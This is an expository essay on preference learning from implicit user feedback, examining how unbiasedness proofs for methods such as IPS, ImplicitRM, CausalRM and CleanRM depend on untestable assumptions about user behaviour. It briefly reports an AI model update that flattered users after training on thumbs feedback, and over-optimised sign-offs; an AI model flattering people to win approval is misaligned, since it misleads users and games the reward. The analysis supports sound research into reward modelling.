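# How much provable unbiasedness in preference learning depends on untestable causal assumptions

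## What does it mean for a model of people's preferences to be unbiased?

A reward model scores an AI system's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers of language models such as the one behind ChatGPT use these scores in training, so that the models give more of the answers people like. Increasingly, they want to learn the scores from what users do, such as copying an answer or marking it with a thumbs-up. This feedback is lopsided because some users and some types of question produce far more of it than others. Researchers have designed methods that correct for the imbalance, and many come with a mathematical proof that the resulting estimate of preference is unbiased. Each proof assumes a user model, an account of how a user's preference, attention and circumstances produce the recorded feedback. Part of that account cannot be tested using the feedback itself.

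### How developers use reward models

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, typically by asking people to choose between two answers to the same prompt and adjusting the model's scores until the chosen answer tends to score higher. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model. In this last step, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the language model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with its reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Errors in the reward model therefore carry over to the language model, which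 will produce more of any kind of answer that the reward model scores too highly.

Paid annotators have traditionally supplied the preferences. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that large, high-quality sets of comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and Lambert estimates that even a smaller contract, delivered over about six weeks, costs roughly $500,000. Annotators who follow a company's guidelines may also not share the priorities of everyday users, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue from their work at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

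Implicit feedback is behaviour recorded as people use a product, such as clicks and copies. It comes from the users themselves, needs no labelling and arrives quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-software company Cursor, describes turning users' responses into reward signals and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. They argue for using real users because, while a computer is fairly easy to simulate, a person is not.

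But the feedback that users leave is sparse and uneven. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict "Love" reactions, a heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The reactions cluster in areas such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave them at the end of a conversation. Training a language model on the resulting score raised Love reactions by 28% in a live test, but over-optimisation could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In *CharacterFlywheel*, another Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They kept annotators' judgments as the main reward because the user signals stayed noisy after extensive filtering. They used two of those signals, whether the user continued the conversation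 and whether the user gave a thumbs-up, to select training examples. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

### Unbiased, accurate and consistent

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about some quantity, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that satisfy the user. It is unbiased if, under the stated assumptions, its guesses over repeated samples average to the true value, though any single guess may still be far off.

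An estimator's typical error depends on its variance as well as its bias. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next, and an estimator with a little bias and low variance can be more accurate than an unbiased one with high variance. Consistency is a separate property. A consistent estimator settles on the true value as the data grow. Suppose a company has a million answers, all with honest ratings, and estimates the share that users liked by drawing one answer at random and reporting 100% if the user liked it and 0% if not. That estimate is unbiased, but it would be no more accurate with a billion answers. Other estimators are consistent but biased, with a small bias that fades as data accumulate.

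Whether an estimate is unbiased also depends on what it is meant to estimate. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and withdrew it within days. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, and that user feedback had likely amplified it because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. An estimate of how often users would press thumbs-up could be unbiased and still reward flattery. Correcting for who gives feedback does not close the gap between what the feedback measures and what the developer wants.

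### What users would have said

Most users never rate an answer, so the "true value" needs a careful definition. Statisticians define such values using potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each possible course of events. A patient has one outcome with a drug and another without it, and a doctor observes only one of the two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply this idea to preferences. In their framework, each person has a potential choice for every prompt and every pair of answers, but the data contain only the choice for the pair the person saw. For ratings, the potential outcome is what a user would say about an answer, even if the system never showed it or the user read it without rating it. The true satisfaction rate is the average over all these potential ratings, recorded or not.

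An item's propensity is the probability that someone sees, rates or acts on it, so that feedback about it is recorded. It depends partly on the logging policy, the system that chose what to show users while the data were collected. If that system randomly shows the short version of an answer nine times in ten and the long version otherwise, the company knows both probabilities because it wrote the rule. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) calls this the experimental setting and contrasts it with an observational setting, such as a film-streaming service where users choose what to watch and rate. In the observational setting, the analyst has to estimate the propensities, and the estimates depend on a user model. Chatbot feedback usually involves both settings, since the system picks the answer and the user decides whether to react.

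### Weighting by one over the propensity

If only one in ten answers of some kind gets a rating, each rating can stand in for ten answers. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) applies this idea by weighting each recorded piece of feedback by one over its propensity. Take N answers. Let yᵢ be 1 if answer i satisfies its user and 0 if not, let oᵢ be 1 if the user rates it and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the probability that oᵢ is 1. The estimate, and its average over repeated samples, are:

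Estimate = (1/N) Σ oᵢyᵢ / pᵢ

Average of the estimate = (1/N) Σ pᵢyᵢ / pᵢ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ

The second line replaces oᵢ by its average, which is pᵢ by definition. The propensities then cancel, leaving the true share. This holds even if users do not decide independently of one another. However, every relevant kind of answer must have some chance of being rated, a condition called overlap, because weighting cannot correct for kinds of answers that are never rated.

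In a hypothetical example of the correction, a chatbot gives 500 coding answers and 500 chat answers. The coding answers satisfy more users, and coding users rate answers more often.

| | Coding | Chat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Answers that satisfy the user | 400 (80%) | 200 (40%) | 600 (60%) |
| Answers with a rating | 200 (40%) | 50 (10%) | 250 |
| Positive ratings | 160 | 20 | 180 (72% of ratings) |
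| Weight of each rating | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 1/0.1 = 10 | |
| Positive ratings after weighting | 400 | 200 | 600 |

The raw ratings put user satisfaction at 72%, but the true rate is 60%. Coding makes up half of the answers but four-fifths of the ratings, so its higher satisfaction rate counts for too much. Weighting gives the correct total of 160/0.4 + 20/0.1 = 600 satisfying answers out of 1,000. Such differences in feedback rates between topics are plausible in practice. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of users who copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from open-ended conversation, whether or not they liked it.

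The correction works because of the example's assumption that, within a topic, whether a user rates an answer does not depend on whether the answer satisfied them. The log shows that 40% of coding answers got a rating, and the calculation uses that rate for every coding answer. But the proof requires the rating rate among satisfied coding users, since dissatisfied users add nothing to the sum. That rate can't be calculated from the log, which doesn't show whether users who left no rating were satisfied.

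Even if the premise holds, the estimate varies, because the counts in the table are averages. If users decide independently whether to rate, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points around the true value of 60%. The raw share has a standard deviation of only about 2.4 points, but around the wrong value of 72%. With only 100 answers, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 15.5 points for the weighted estimate and 14 for the raw share, so the biased estimate is slightly more accurate. With 100,000 answers, the weighted estimate is typically within half a point of the truth, while the raw share is still 12 points off.

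According to *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021), the survey estimator from which IPS descends favours unbiasedness over precision. Schnabel and colleagues also tried a variant of IPS that divides by the sum of the weights rather than by N. It often has lower variance but introduces a small bias.

A reward model scores every answer instead of producing a single percentage, so researchers apply the same argument to its training loss, the average error that training tries to reduce. If we replace yᵢ with the model's error on answer i, the weighted error over the rated answers equals, on average, the error over all answers. Wang and colleagues mean something similar when they call a reward model unbiased, since their theorem concerns the loss. This basic guarantee holds for a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. Training, however, picks the model with the lowest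 estimated loss, which will be low partly by luck. For predicted ratings, Schnabel and colleagues prove a limit on how far the true error can exceed the estimate, and the limit loosens as propensities get smaller.

### Identification and estimation

Suppose now that satisfied users are more likely to leave a rating. Of the 500 coding answers, only 250 satisfy the user, and 160 of the satisfied users and 40 of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Of the 500 chat answers, 100 satisfy the user, and 20 of the satisfied users and 30 of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The log again contains 160 positive and 40 negative ratings for coding, and 20 positive and 30 negative for chat. IPS with the topic-level rates therefore still estimates that 60% of answers satisfy the user, although the true share is now 35%.

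A larger log would not help, since both accounts predict the same proportions at any size. The problem is identification, which concerns whether the distribution of the observable data and the assumptions together determine the quantity the analyst wants. Estimation is the separate problem of how well that quantity can be inferred from a finite sample. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) describes identification as "what" can be learned from data and statistical inference as "how" to learn it. It traces the term to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 used it for the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations. One of its examples is missing data, where the analyst knows the distribution of the recorded outcomes and asks about the unrecorded ones. In the chatbot example, the premise about rating within a topic connects the recorded ratings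 to the unrecorded ones. The log identifies the satisfaction rate as 60% under that premise, but is compatible with both 60% and 35% if the premise is dropped.

Identification does not guarantee a usable estimate either. *What can be estimated?* (2019) examines the common habit in causal inference research of treating "identifiable" as a synonym for "estimable from data". If one chat user in 100,000 left a rating, the premise would still identify the satisfaction rate, but a log of 500 chat answers would almost certainly contain no ratings.

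### From sample surveys to reward models

The weighting rule comes from survey statistics. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952 for samples in which some members of the population are more likely to be selected than others. The survey's designers set those chances, so they knew the propensities. Researchers in causal inference later applied the same rule to observational data, where they had to estimate each person's chance of receiving a treatment.

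Schnabel and colleagues brought the method to recommender systems in 2016, arguing that recommending a film to a user is like giving a treatment to a patient. In one test they took a set of film ratings, with missing values filled in so that they knew every true rating, and revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. They then scored several deliberately flawed predictors. One rated some one-star films as five-star films and had a true average error of 0.102 stars. Another rated some four-star films as five-star films and had a true average error of 0.026. Averaging over only the revealed ratings gave errors of 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked better. IPS recovered both true values on average over 50 draws. Because the researchers had set the propensities themselves, the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show how well anyone can estimate propensities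 for real users.

The next application was search ranking. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) treated the propensity of a click as the chance that a searcher looks at a result in a given position, and proposed a small randomised experiment to measure it. They also stated that the propensities may depend only on observable information, which is the same kind of premise as the one about rating within a topic. For reward models, Wang and colleagues assume that a user copies an answer exactly when the user likes it and is disposed to act. The log doesn't record these two conditions separately, so both the preference and the propensity have to be estimated from the same record of copies.

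## What do the unbiasedness theorems for reward models prove?

Wang and colleagues prove that the training loss of their method, ImplicitRM, is unbiased. The proof is correct, but the way the method turns a log of copies into training labels means that one of the proof's premises holds only if the reward model already gives the right answers.

### How ImplicitRM uses copies

Let Y* be 1 if the user likes an answer and 0 if not. Let T be 1 if the user is inclined to act on the answer and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the log shows a copy. The user model is then a single equation:

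Y = Y* × T

It sorts answers into four groups. Suppose users like 60% of answers of some type and are inclined to act on half of them, whether or not they like them. Out of 1,000 such answers:

| Group | User likes it | User is inclined to act | Log shows a copy | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 300 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 300 |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 200 |
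| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 200 |

A copied answer must belong to the first group. The 700 uncopied answers are a mixture of the other three, and the log doesn't show which is which. ImplicitRM therefore splits each uncopied answer between the three groups according to how likely each one is. Let r be the estimated probability that users like an answer, given the prompt and the text, and let e be the estimated probability that they are inclined to act. The weights for an uncopied answer are:

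Positive and passive: r(1 − e) / (1 − re)

Negative and active: (1 − r)e / (1 − re)

Negative and passive: (1 − r)(1 − e) / (1 − re)

The denominator is the probability that the user doesn't copy the answer. The paper's formulas also contain a small smoothing constant. With r = 0.6 and e = 0.5, the weights are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, so training treats an uncopied answer as 3/7 liked and 4/7 disliked.

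Two small neural networks supply r and e, and each has its own loss. The preference loss for one answer is

−w log r − (1 − w) log(1 − r)

where w is 1 for a copied answer and the "positive and passive" weight for an uncopied one. This is the standard cross-entropy loss for yes-or-no labels, with the fraction w in place of the label. The action loss has the same form, except that an uncopied answer gets the "negative and active" weight. In each round of training, the method computes r and e, works out the weights, holds them fixed and adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the two losses. The preference network then serves as the reward model.

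### The theorem and its premises

The ideal loss is the cross-entropy a developer could calculate, with Y* in place of w, if the log recorded what every user liked. According to the theorem, the preference loss equals the ideal loss on average if the estimated group weights equal the true probabilities of belonging to each group.

The proof takes two steps. First, if the weights are correct, w is the probability that the user liked the answer, given whether they copied it, so averaging w over copied and uncopied answers gives the overall probability of liking. In the example, this is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Second, because the loss is linear in w, the average loss is the same as if training had used Y* itself.

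This argument does not depend on the user model, Y = Y* × T. If the "feedback" were a coin toss with no connection to the answer, the true probability of liking given the coin would equal the overall probability of liking, and the theorem would still hold. The method uses the user model earlier, to calculate the weights, so the theorem's practical value depends on the premises behind that calculation.

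One premise is that users never copy an answer they dislike. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give misclicks as an example. The premise also fails when a programmer deliberately copies faulty code to ask what went wrong. If users like 40% of answers, copy 60% of those and copy 10% of the answers they dislike, the copy rate is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3. One copy in five then comes from a dissatisfied user, but the method counts every copied answer as liked.

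The paper also assumes that preference and action are independent, given the prompt and the answer. Real users may well violate this, since people who are delighted with an answer have more reason to act on it. The preference loss can still be unbiased if e is defined as the probability that a user *who likes the answer* acts on it, because dissatisfied users' inclination to act doesn't affect the log or w. Independence would matter more if a company measured e separately, for example from how active its users are in general.

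The last premise, that the weights are true, is much more demanding. Dividing the "positive and passive" weight by the "negative and passive" weight gives r/(1 − r), and dividing the "negative and active" weight by the "negative and passive" weight gives e/(1 − e), so the weights determine r and e. Without the smoothing constant, the estimated weights can all be true only if the estimated r and e are true. The theorem therefore proves that the loss is unbiased when the reward model is already right, but doesn't prove that training will make it right.

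Even then, the guarantee covers only the prompts and answers in the log, because the ideal loss is an average over those. Reinforcement learning later pushes the language model towards answers that may not be in the log.

### Many preferences fit the same copy rate

Could training find the true r and e on its own? The log shows how often users copy a given type of answer, and under the user model this rate is the product re. A copy rate of 0.3 is compatible with very different levels of satisfaction:

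| Per 1,000 answers | r = 0.3, e = 1 | r = 0.6, e = 0.5 | r = 1, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that users like | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Copies | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Answers that users like but don't copy | 0 | 300 | 700 |

ImplicitRM's objective comes from maximising the likelihood of the recorded copies. That likelihood depends on r and e only through their product, so it is the same for all three columns and for any other r between 0.3 and 1 with a matching e.

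The update rule shows what training does in this situation. The derivation that follows is not in Wang and colleagues' paper. It considers one type of answer with true copy rate c, and it assumes unlimited data, a smoothing constant of zero and rounds of training that each minimise both losses completely. Cross-entropy is lowest when r equals the average of w, so one round gives:

New r = c + (1 − c) × r(1 − e) / (1 − re)

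If re = c, then 1 − c and 1 − re cancel, which leaves re + r(1 − e) = r, so the estimate doesn't change. The same algebra holds for e, so every pair r and e whose product is c is a fixed point of the training procedure. The actual method uses smaller gradient steps, which stop at the same points.

The starting values decide which of these points training reaches. Rearranging the update for r, and the matching one for e, gives:

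1 − new r = (1 − r) × (1 − c) / (1 − re)

1 − new e = (1 − e) × (1 − c) / (1 − re)

Both right-hand sides contain the same factor, so the ratio of 1 − r to 1 − e never changes. With a copy rate of 0.3, training that starts from r = 0.5 and e = 0.5 ends with both at about 0.55. Training that starts from r = 0.9 and e = 0.5 ends at r = 0.87 and e = 0.35, and swapping those starting values swaps the final values. More data would not bring these three results closer together.

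This can undo the correction the method is meant to make. Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and copy half of the ones they like, for a copy rate of 0.3. They like 80% of conversational answers but copy only a tenth of the ones they like, for a copy rate of 0.08. If r and e start at 0.5 for both types, training ends with a preference score r of 0.55 for factual answers and 0.28 for conversational ones. Factual answers score higher, as they do in the raw copy rates, even though users prefer the conversational ones. Whenever all types of answer share the same starting values, the final r rises with the copy rate, so the scores rank the types in the same order as the raw copy rates.

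In a real network, an update based on one answer also changes the scores of similar answers, so the network's limited flexibility may rule out some combinations of r and e. Early stopping may also end training before it converges. These features will select some solution, but the selection won't be based on evidence in the data about which solution is true.

The design of ImplicitRM adds a further symmetry, because its two networks have the same architecture, take the same frozen representation of the prompt and answer as input, and have mirror-image losses. Swapping the networks therefore doesn't change how well the model fits the log. Even if the architecture narrowed the possibilities to a single pair of functions, we couldn't tell from the log which was preference and which was the inclination to act.

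Any positive smoothing constant breaks the tie, leaving only one fixed point for a given type of answer, where r equals e and both are close to the square root of the copy rate. This doesn't help, because there is no reason to think that users are as likely to act on an answer as to like it. If the constant is tiny, the estimates also drift towards this point so slowly that training will probably end first.

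### Restrictions that would remove the ambiguity

An outside measurement of e would determine r, which is the copy rate divided by e. A weaker option is to assume that e is the same for all answers. Copy rates are then proportional to r, so the analyst can tell from the log which answers users like more, but not how many users like them. To find that number too, the analyst could assume that at least one type of answer pleases every user, in which case the highest copy rate equals e.

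If e varies only by topic, a developer can infer preferences between answers on the same topic from the log, but can't compare answers across topics, such as coding and conversation, unless each topic has some answer that everybody likes. The developer could build this assumption about e into ImplicitRM by giving the action network only the topic as input. The network's estimate of users' inclination to act would then be the same for every answer on a topic, so it couldn't account for differences between those answers.

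Recommender systems often rely on restrictions like these. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) defines propensity as the probability that an interaction appears in the data, given that the user is interested in the item. It assumes this probability is the same for all users and calculates it from each item's interaction count. Earlier work had used a power law for this, which produced large differences in weight even among popular items. The paper replaces it with a flatter curve based on the log-sigmoid function. Both curves attribute part of an item's popularity to its propensity and the rest to how much people like it, but they divide it differently, so the same clicks lead to different estimates of preference.

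### What the simulated experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which every answer already has a rating. They used helpfulness scores from HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall scores from UltraFeedback, and the severity of potential harm from PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each scale at its median to get a "true" preference of 0 or 1, simulated users who copy some of the preferred answers, and trained reward models on the simulated copies. The test sets kept their original labels.

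The table gives the R² of some of the methods compared. R² is the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the average label has an R² of 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| IPS | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
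| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| Non-negative PU learning | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| LaGAM | 0.232 | 0.465 | 0.754 |
| SelectMix | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The uncorrected model treats every uncopied answer as disliked. A doubly robust estimator combines a propensity model with a prediction of the missing feedback, and only one of the two has to be correct. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which includes LaGAM, treats the log as known positives plus unlabelled examples that may be positive or negative. SelectMix is a method for training on unreliable labels.

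ImplicitRM has the highest R² on all three datasets. The two textbook corrections, IPS and doubly robust estimation, both did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, and doubly robust estimation also did worse on PKU-SafeRLHF. Wang and colleagues explain that most debiasing methods require explicit ratings, both positive and negative. To apply them to copies, the researchers had to label uncopied answers as negative, which mislabels every answer that a user liked but didn't copy. The theorems behind IPS and doubly robust estimation remain true, but they assume that the labels in the log are correct.

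The simulation is easier than the problem that motivated the method. Each preferred answer starts with a probability of 1 that the simulated user acts, and each of the others with a probability of 0.5. The second number has no effect, since the log never shows a copy of an answer that the user dislikes. An earlier draft, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference* (2026), describes the next step, in which the researchers randomly mask or unmask preferred answers until a chosen share of them, α, appears as copies. If this masking is uniform, as the description suggests, every preferred answer is equally likely to appear as a copy. In that case, the simulation leaves out the paper's own example of selection bias, in which users copy factual answers more readily than conversational ones.

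With uniform masking, the copy rate is α times the true preference, so raw copy rates rank the answers correctly. The uncorrected model's main fault is that its scores are too low, and almost any method that raises them will improve R². Suppose half of the answers are preferred, the text makes clear which ones, and users copy half of those. A model trained on the raw copies gives preferred answers a score of 0.5 and the others 0, for an R² of 0.50. Replacing each score with its square root raises the 0.5 to 0.71 and the R² to 0.83. ImplicitRM's updates lead to these same square roots when they start from equal values, yet taking a square root uses no information about how often users act. A large gain over the uncorrected model is therefore weak evidence that ImplicitRM has separated preference from action. Its advantage over PU learning is harder to explain this way, since those methods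 also correct for missing positives, but it is much smaller.

The paper's ablation study, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, raises another doubt. In one variant, Wang and colleagues set the "positive and passive" weight to zero and rescale the others. Every uncopied answer then counts as fully disliked, so the preference loss is the same as the uncorrected model's. Yet the variant's R² is 0.244 on HelpSteer and 0.446 on UltraFeedback, compared with 0.118 and 0.146 for the uncorrected model. Unless the description leaves something out, the difference must come from tuning or other details of training. This difference is several times larger than ImplicitRM's lead over its best competitor, which is between 0.03 and 0.05 on each dataset.

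In a second variant, they freeze the action network, which lowers R² to 0.219 on HelpSteer. They conclude that users' inclination to act differs between answers. But a frozen network would also do badly if everyone had the same inclination and the network's fixed output were wrong.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two language models to refuse harmful requests, and another language model judged the results. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B's safety score was 0.838 after training with the uncorrected reward model and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. The simulation differs most from real behaviour here, because the "preference" in PKU-SafeRLHF is the annotators' judgment of how harmful an answer is, so the simulated users copy answers for being harmless. A real user who asks for help with malware is more likely to copy the answer that provides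 it, so even a perfect estimate of what such users like would not make a language model safer.

Simulations of this kind are still useful because the researchers know the true labels and can check whether an algorithm works when its assumptions hold. A method that fails under those conditions is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. For example, the experiments show that labelling uncopied answers as negative can make textbook corrections counterproductive. But the simulated users obey Y = Y* × T because the researchers programmed them to, so no result from such a simulation is evidence that real users do.

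### CausalRM and mistaken feedback

Many of the same researchers also developed *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026), a method for learning from clicks, copies and upvotes. This feedback contains errors, and it is incomplete because users give it mainly on answers they feel strongly about. CausalRM handles the errors with a modified loss, which the researchers prove equivalent to the ordinary loss on error-free feedback. It handles the selection by weighting each piece of feedback using its propensity. The reported safety gains after training a language model are 49.2% on the WildGuardMix benchmark and 32.7% on HarmBench.

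Some of this team had earlier worked out how to combine the two corrections for recommender systems. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, start with two error rates. Let a be the probability that a user who likes an item rates it negatively, and b the probability that a user who dislikes it rates it positively. Let L₁ be the model's loss if the user likes the item and L₀ its loss if not. The corrected losses are:

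For a positive rating: [(1 − b)L₁ − aL₀] / (1 − a − b)

For a negative rating: [(1 − a)L₀ − bL₁] / (1 − a − b)

If the user likes the item, the first formula applies with probability 1 − a and the second with probability a. The L₀ terms cancel, and the average is L₁. If the user dislikes the item, the average is L₀. The errors therefore cancel on average, provided that a and b are correct and add up to less than 1. Dividing each corrected loss by the propensity then accounts for missing ratings, as in ordinary IPS.

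The error rates pose the same difficulty as the action probability in ImplicitRM. If 60% of the ratings for some type of item are positive, the share of users who like it is (0.6 − b)/(1 − a − b), where a is the probability that a user who likes it rates it negatively and b is the probability that a user who doesn't like it rates it positively. The same ratings are consistent with a share of 60% if nobody makes mistakes, 73% if a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, and 36% if a = 0.05 and b = 0.4.

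Li and colleagues get around this with two assumptions. The error rates must be the same for all users and items, and the user must be certain to like the item in some user-item pairs and certain to dislike it in others. Where everyone dislikes the item, all positive ratings are mistakes, so the lowest rate of positive ratings in the data equals b. By the same reasoning, the highest rate equals 1 − a. They consider the second assumption easy to satisfy because it takes only one perfectly reliable positive and one perfectly reliable negative among thousands of ratings. But the formal condition is about probabilities given the recorded features, so some combination of features must guarantee that the user likes the item, and another must guarantee that the user dislikes it. Suppose the lowest rate of positive ratings is 10%. The data would look the same whether everyone dislikes those items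 and a tenth of the ratings are errors, or there are no errors and a tenth of the users like them.

The propensity weights depend on the same kind of assumption as those in the chatbot example, with the recorded features of the user and item in place of the topic. That assumption is doubtful for CausalRM because the method is meant to address cases where strong feelings prompt people to respond, and propensities can correct for those feelings only as far as the recorded features predict them. Li and colleagues also offer a doubly robust version, which remains unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions of the missing losses are right, but it still requires a and b to be right.

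### Other methods with proofs

Similar guarantees exist for comparisons between two answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that annotators pick the wrong answer with a fixed probability η, the same for every pair. If Δ is the difference between the reward model's scores for the chosen and the rejected answer, their loss is

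−log[(exp(Δ) + k) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], with k = η/(1 − η)

With η = 0, this is the usual loss for comparisons. A higher η reduces the influence of pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's predictions, since those labels may be mistakes. The method does not need error-free labels, but it needs η. The researchers note that the true value of η cannot be observed in practice, so they treat k as a setting to tune.

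The paper also proves that overestimating η does no harm, because the loss still has an unbiased optimal solution if the data are cleaner than assumed. However, it assumes that everyone would choose the same answer if nobody made mistakes, and real preferences can differ. Suppose 70% of annotators choose answer A over answer B. With η = 0, the corrected share who truly prefer A is 70%. With η = 0.2 it is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or 83%, and with η = 0.3 it is 100%. If the other 30% truly prefer B, the last correction treats their preferences as errors, and the overall proportion of choices can't show whether this has happened.

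Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, prove an upper limit on the reward model's error instead of unbiasedness. They let the probability of a wrong label vary between answers. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the labels that fit worst. The theorem limits the error on the remaining examples by the sum of two terms. The first measures the mismatch between predictions and labels and can be calculated. The second depends on how many of the remaining labels are wrong, which is unknown. They expect the second term to be small because the filter should have removed most of the wrong labels, but a filter that removes labels at odds with the predictions may also remove labels that reflect unusual tastes.

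They used separate software to estimate how many labels are wrong in common datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, so the "true" preferences in the ImplicitRM experiments are probably fairly reliable records of what the annotators thought. In two other datasets of human preferences, HH-RLHF and SHP, it flagged 39% and 48%. These high rates may partly reflect disagreement between people, which such software can misclassify as error.

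Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, are the most explicit about the missing information. They state that error rates that vary from answer to answer generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone, and they add a small set of clean labels, which a company could get from expert audits or repeated annotation. CleanRM uses these labels to estimate the two error rates for each answer and applies the same corrected loss as Li and colleagues. Its unbiasedness theorem, however, requires the true error rates rather than estimates.

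CleanRM was tested on data in which 5% of the training labels were kept clean and some of the rest were randomly flipped, with probabilities that varied between answers. On HelpSteer, R² was −0.187 without correction, 0.291 for the best competing method and 0.343 for CleanRM. Replacing the individual error rates with a single rate for all answers reduced CleanRM's R² to 0.100, so a loss that is unbiased under uniform errors can perform poorly when error rates vary.

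The clean labels are more informative about preferences than about error rates. For a given type of answer, they show how many users like it, while the noisy labels show how many appear to. These two figures give one equation for two unknown error rates, so many combinations of rates fit. The theorem on recovering the rates therefore needs a further assumption about how preferences relate to the content of the answers. But if the clean labels are accurate and cover every relevant type of answer, the developer can estimate the preferences directly from them, without knowing either rate.

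## Which of these assumptions can data check?

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers of the same type, and each user can press thumbs-up, press thumbs-down or do neither. The log shows 120 thumbs-up, 160 thumbs-down and 720 answers without a rating. Even if every rating is honest, at least two very different groups of users could have produced this log:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 429 (43%) | 600 (60%) |
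| Chance that a satisfied user rates | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| Thumbs-up | 120 | 120 |
| Dissatisfied users | 571 (57%) | 400 (40%) |
| Chance that a dissatisfied user rates | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Thumbs-down | 160 | 160 |
| No rating | 720 | 720 |

In world A, everyone is equally likely to rate, so the raters are typical of all users. In world B, dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The overall rating rate is 28% in both worlds, so inverse propensity scoring estimates 120/0.28, or about 429 satisfied users, in both. That is correct in world A, but world B has 600 satisfied users, so the estimated satisfaction rate there is 17 percentage points too low. The worlds differ only in the 720 users who left no rating, of whom 309 are satisfied in world A and 480 in world B. Many other pairs of rating rates fit the log, and a later section gives the range of satisfaction rates they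 allow.

### Why the two worlds fit equally well

Statisticians call data "missing at random" if, given the recorded information, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. World A meets this condition and world B doesn't. In *Coarsening at random*, Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997) study a broader version for data that narrow a value down to a set of possibilities. A thumbs-up leaves one possibility (the user is satisfied), while silence leaves two. Coarsening at random requires every value in the set to be equally likely to produce the observation, so satisfied and dissatisfied users must be equally likely to stay silent. They prove that when the value of interest has finitely many possibilities, this assumption is compatible with any distribution of the observed data.

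Robins returned to the theorem in a 2015 talk, *Non-ignorable Missing Data*. If every case has some chance of being completely observed, the missing-at-random assumption determines the distribution of the complete data, but it also fits any distribution of the observed data, so no observed data could contradict it.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, take any model in which missingness depends on the missing values and fit it to the data. They then keep everything the fitted model implies about the recorded values, but make the missing values follow the same distribution as comparable recorded values. The likelihood depends only on the recorded part, so the new model fits exactly as well as the old one. In the thumbs example, world B has 480 satisfied and 240 dissatisfied users among the silent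 720. Dividing the 720 in the raters' proportions of 120 to 160 instead gives 309 satisfied and 411 dissatisfied, which is world A.

Molenberghs and colleagues reanalysed a survey taken a month before Slovenians voted on independence from Yugoslavia. People who stayed at home would count as voting no, so the survey had to estimate the share who would both turn out and vote yes, but some respondents had answered "don't know". An earlier analysis by Rubin and colleagues had estimated this share at 89.2% with a missing-at-random model and 78.2% with a model in which missingness depended on the answers. The actual share was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues found models that reproduced the recorded counts perfectly but filled in the missing answers very differently. The missing-at-random counterpart of these models also fitted perfectly, and its estimate was again 89.2%.

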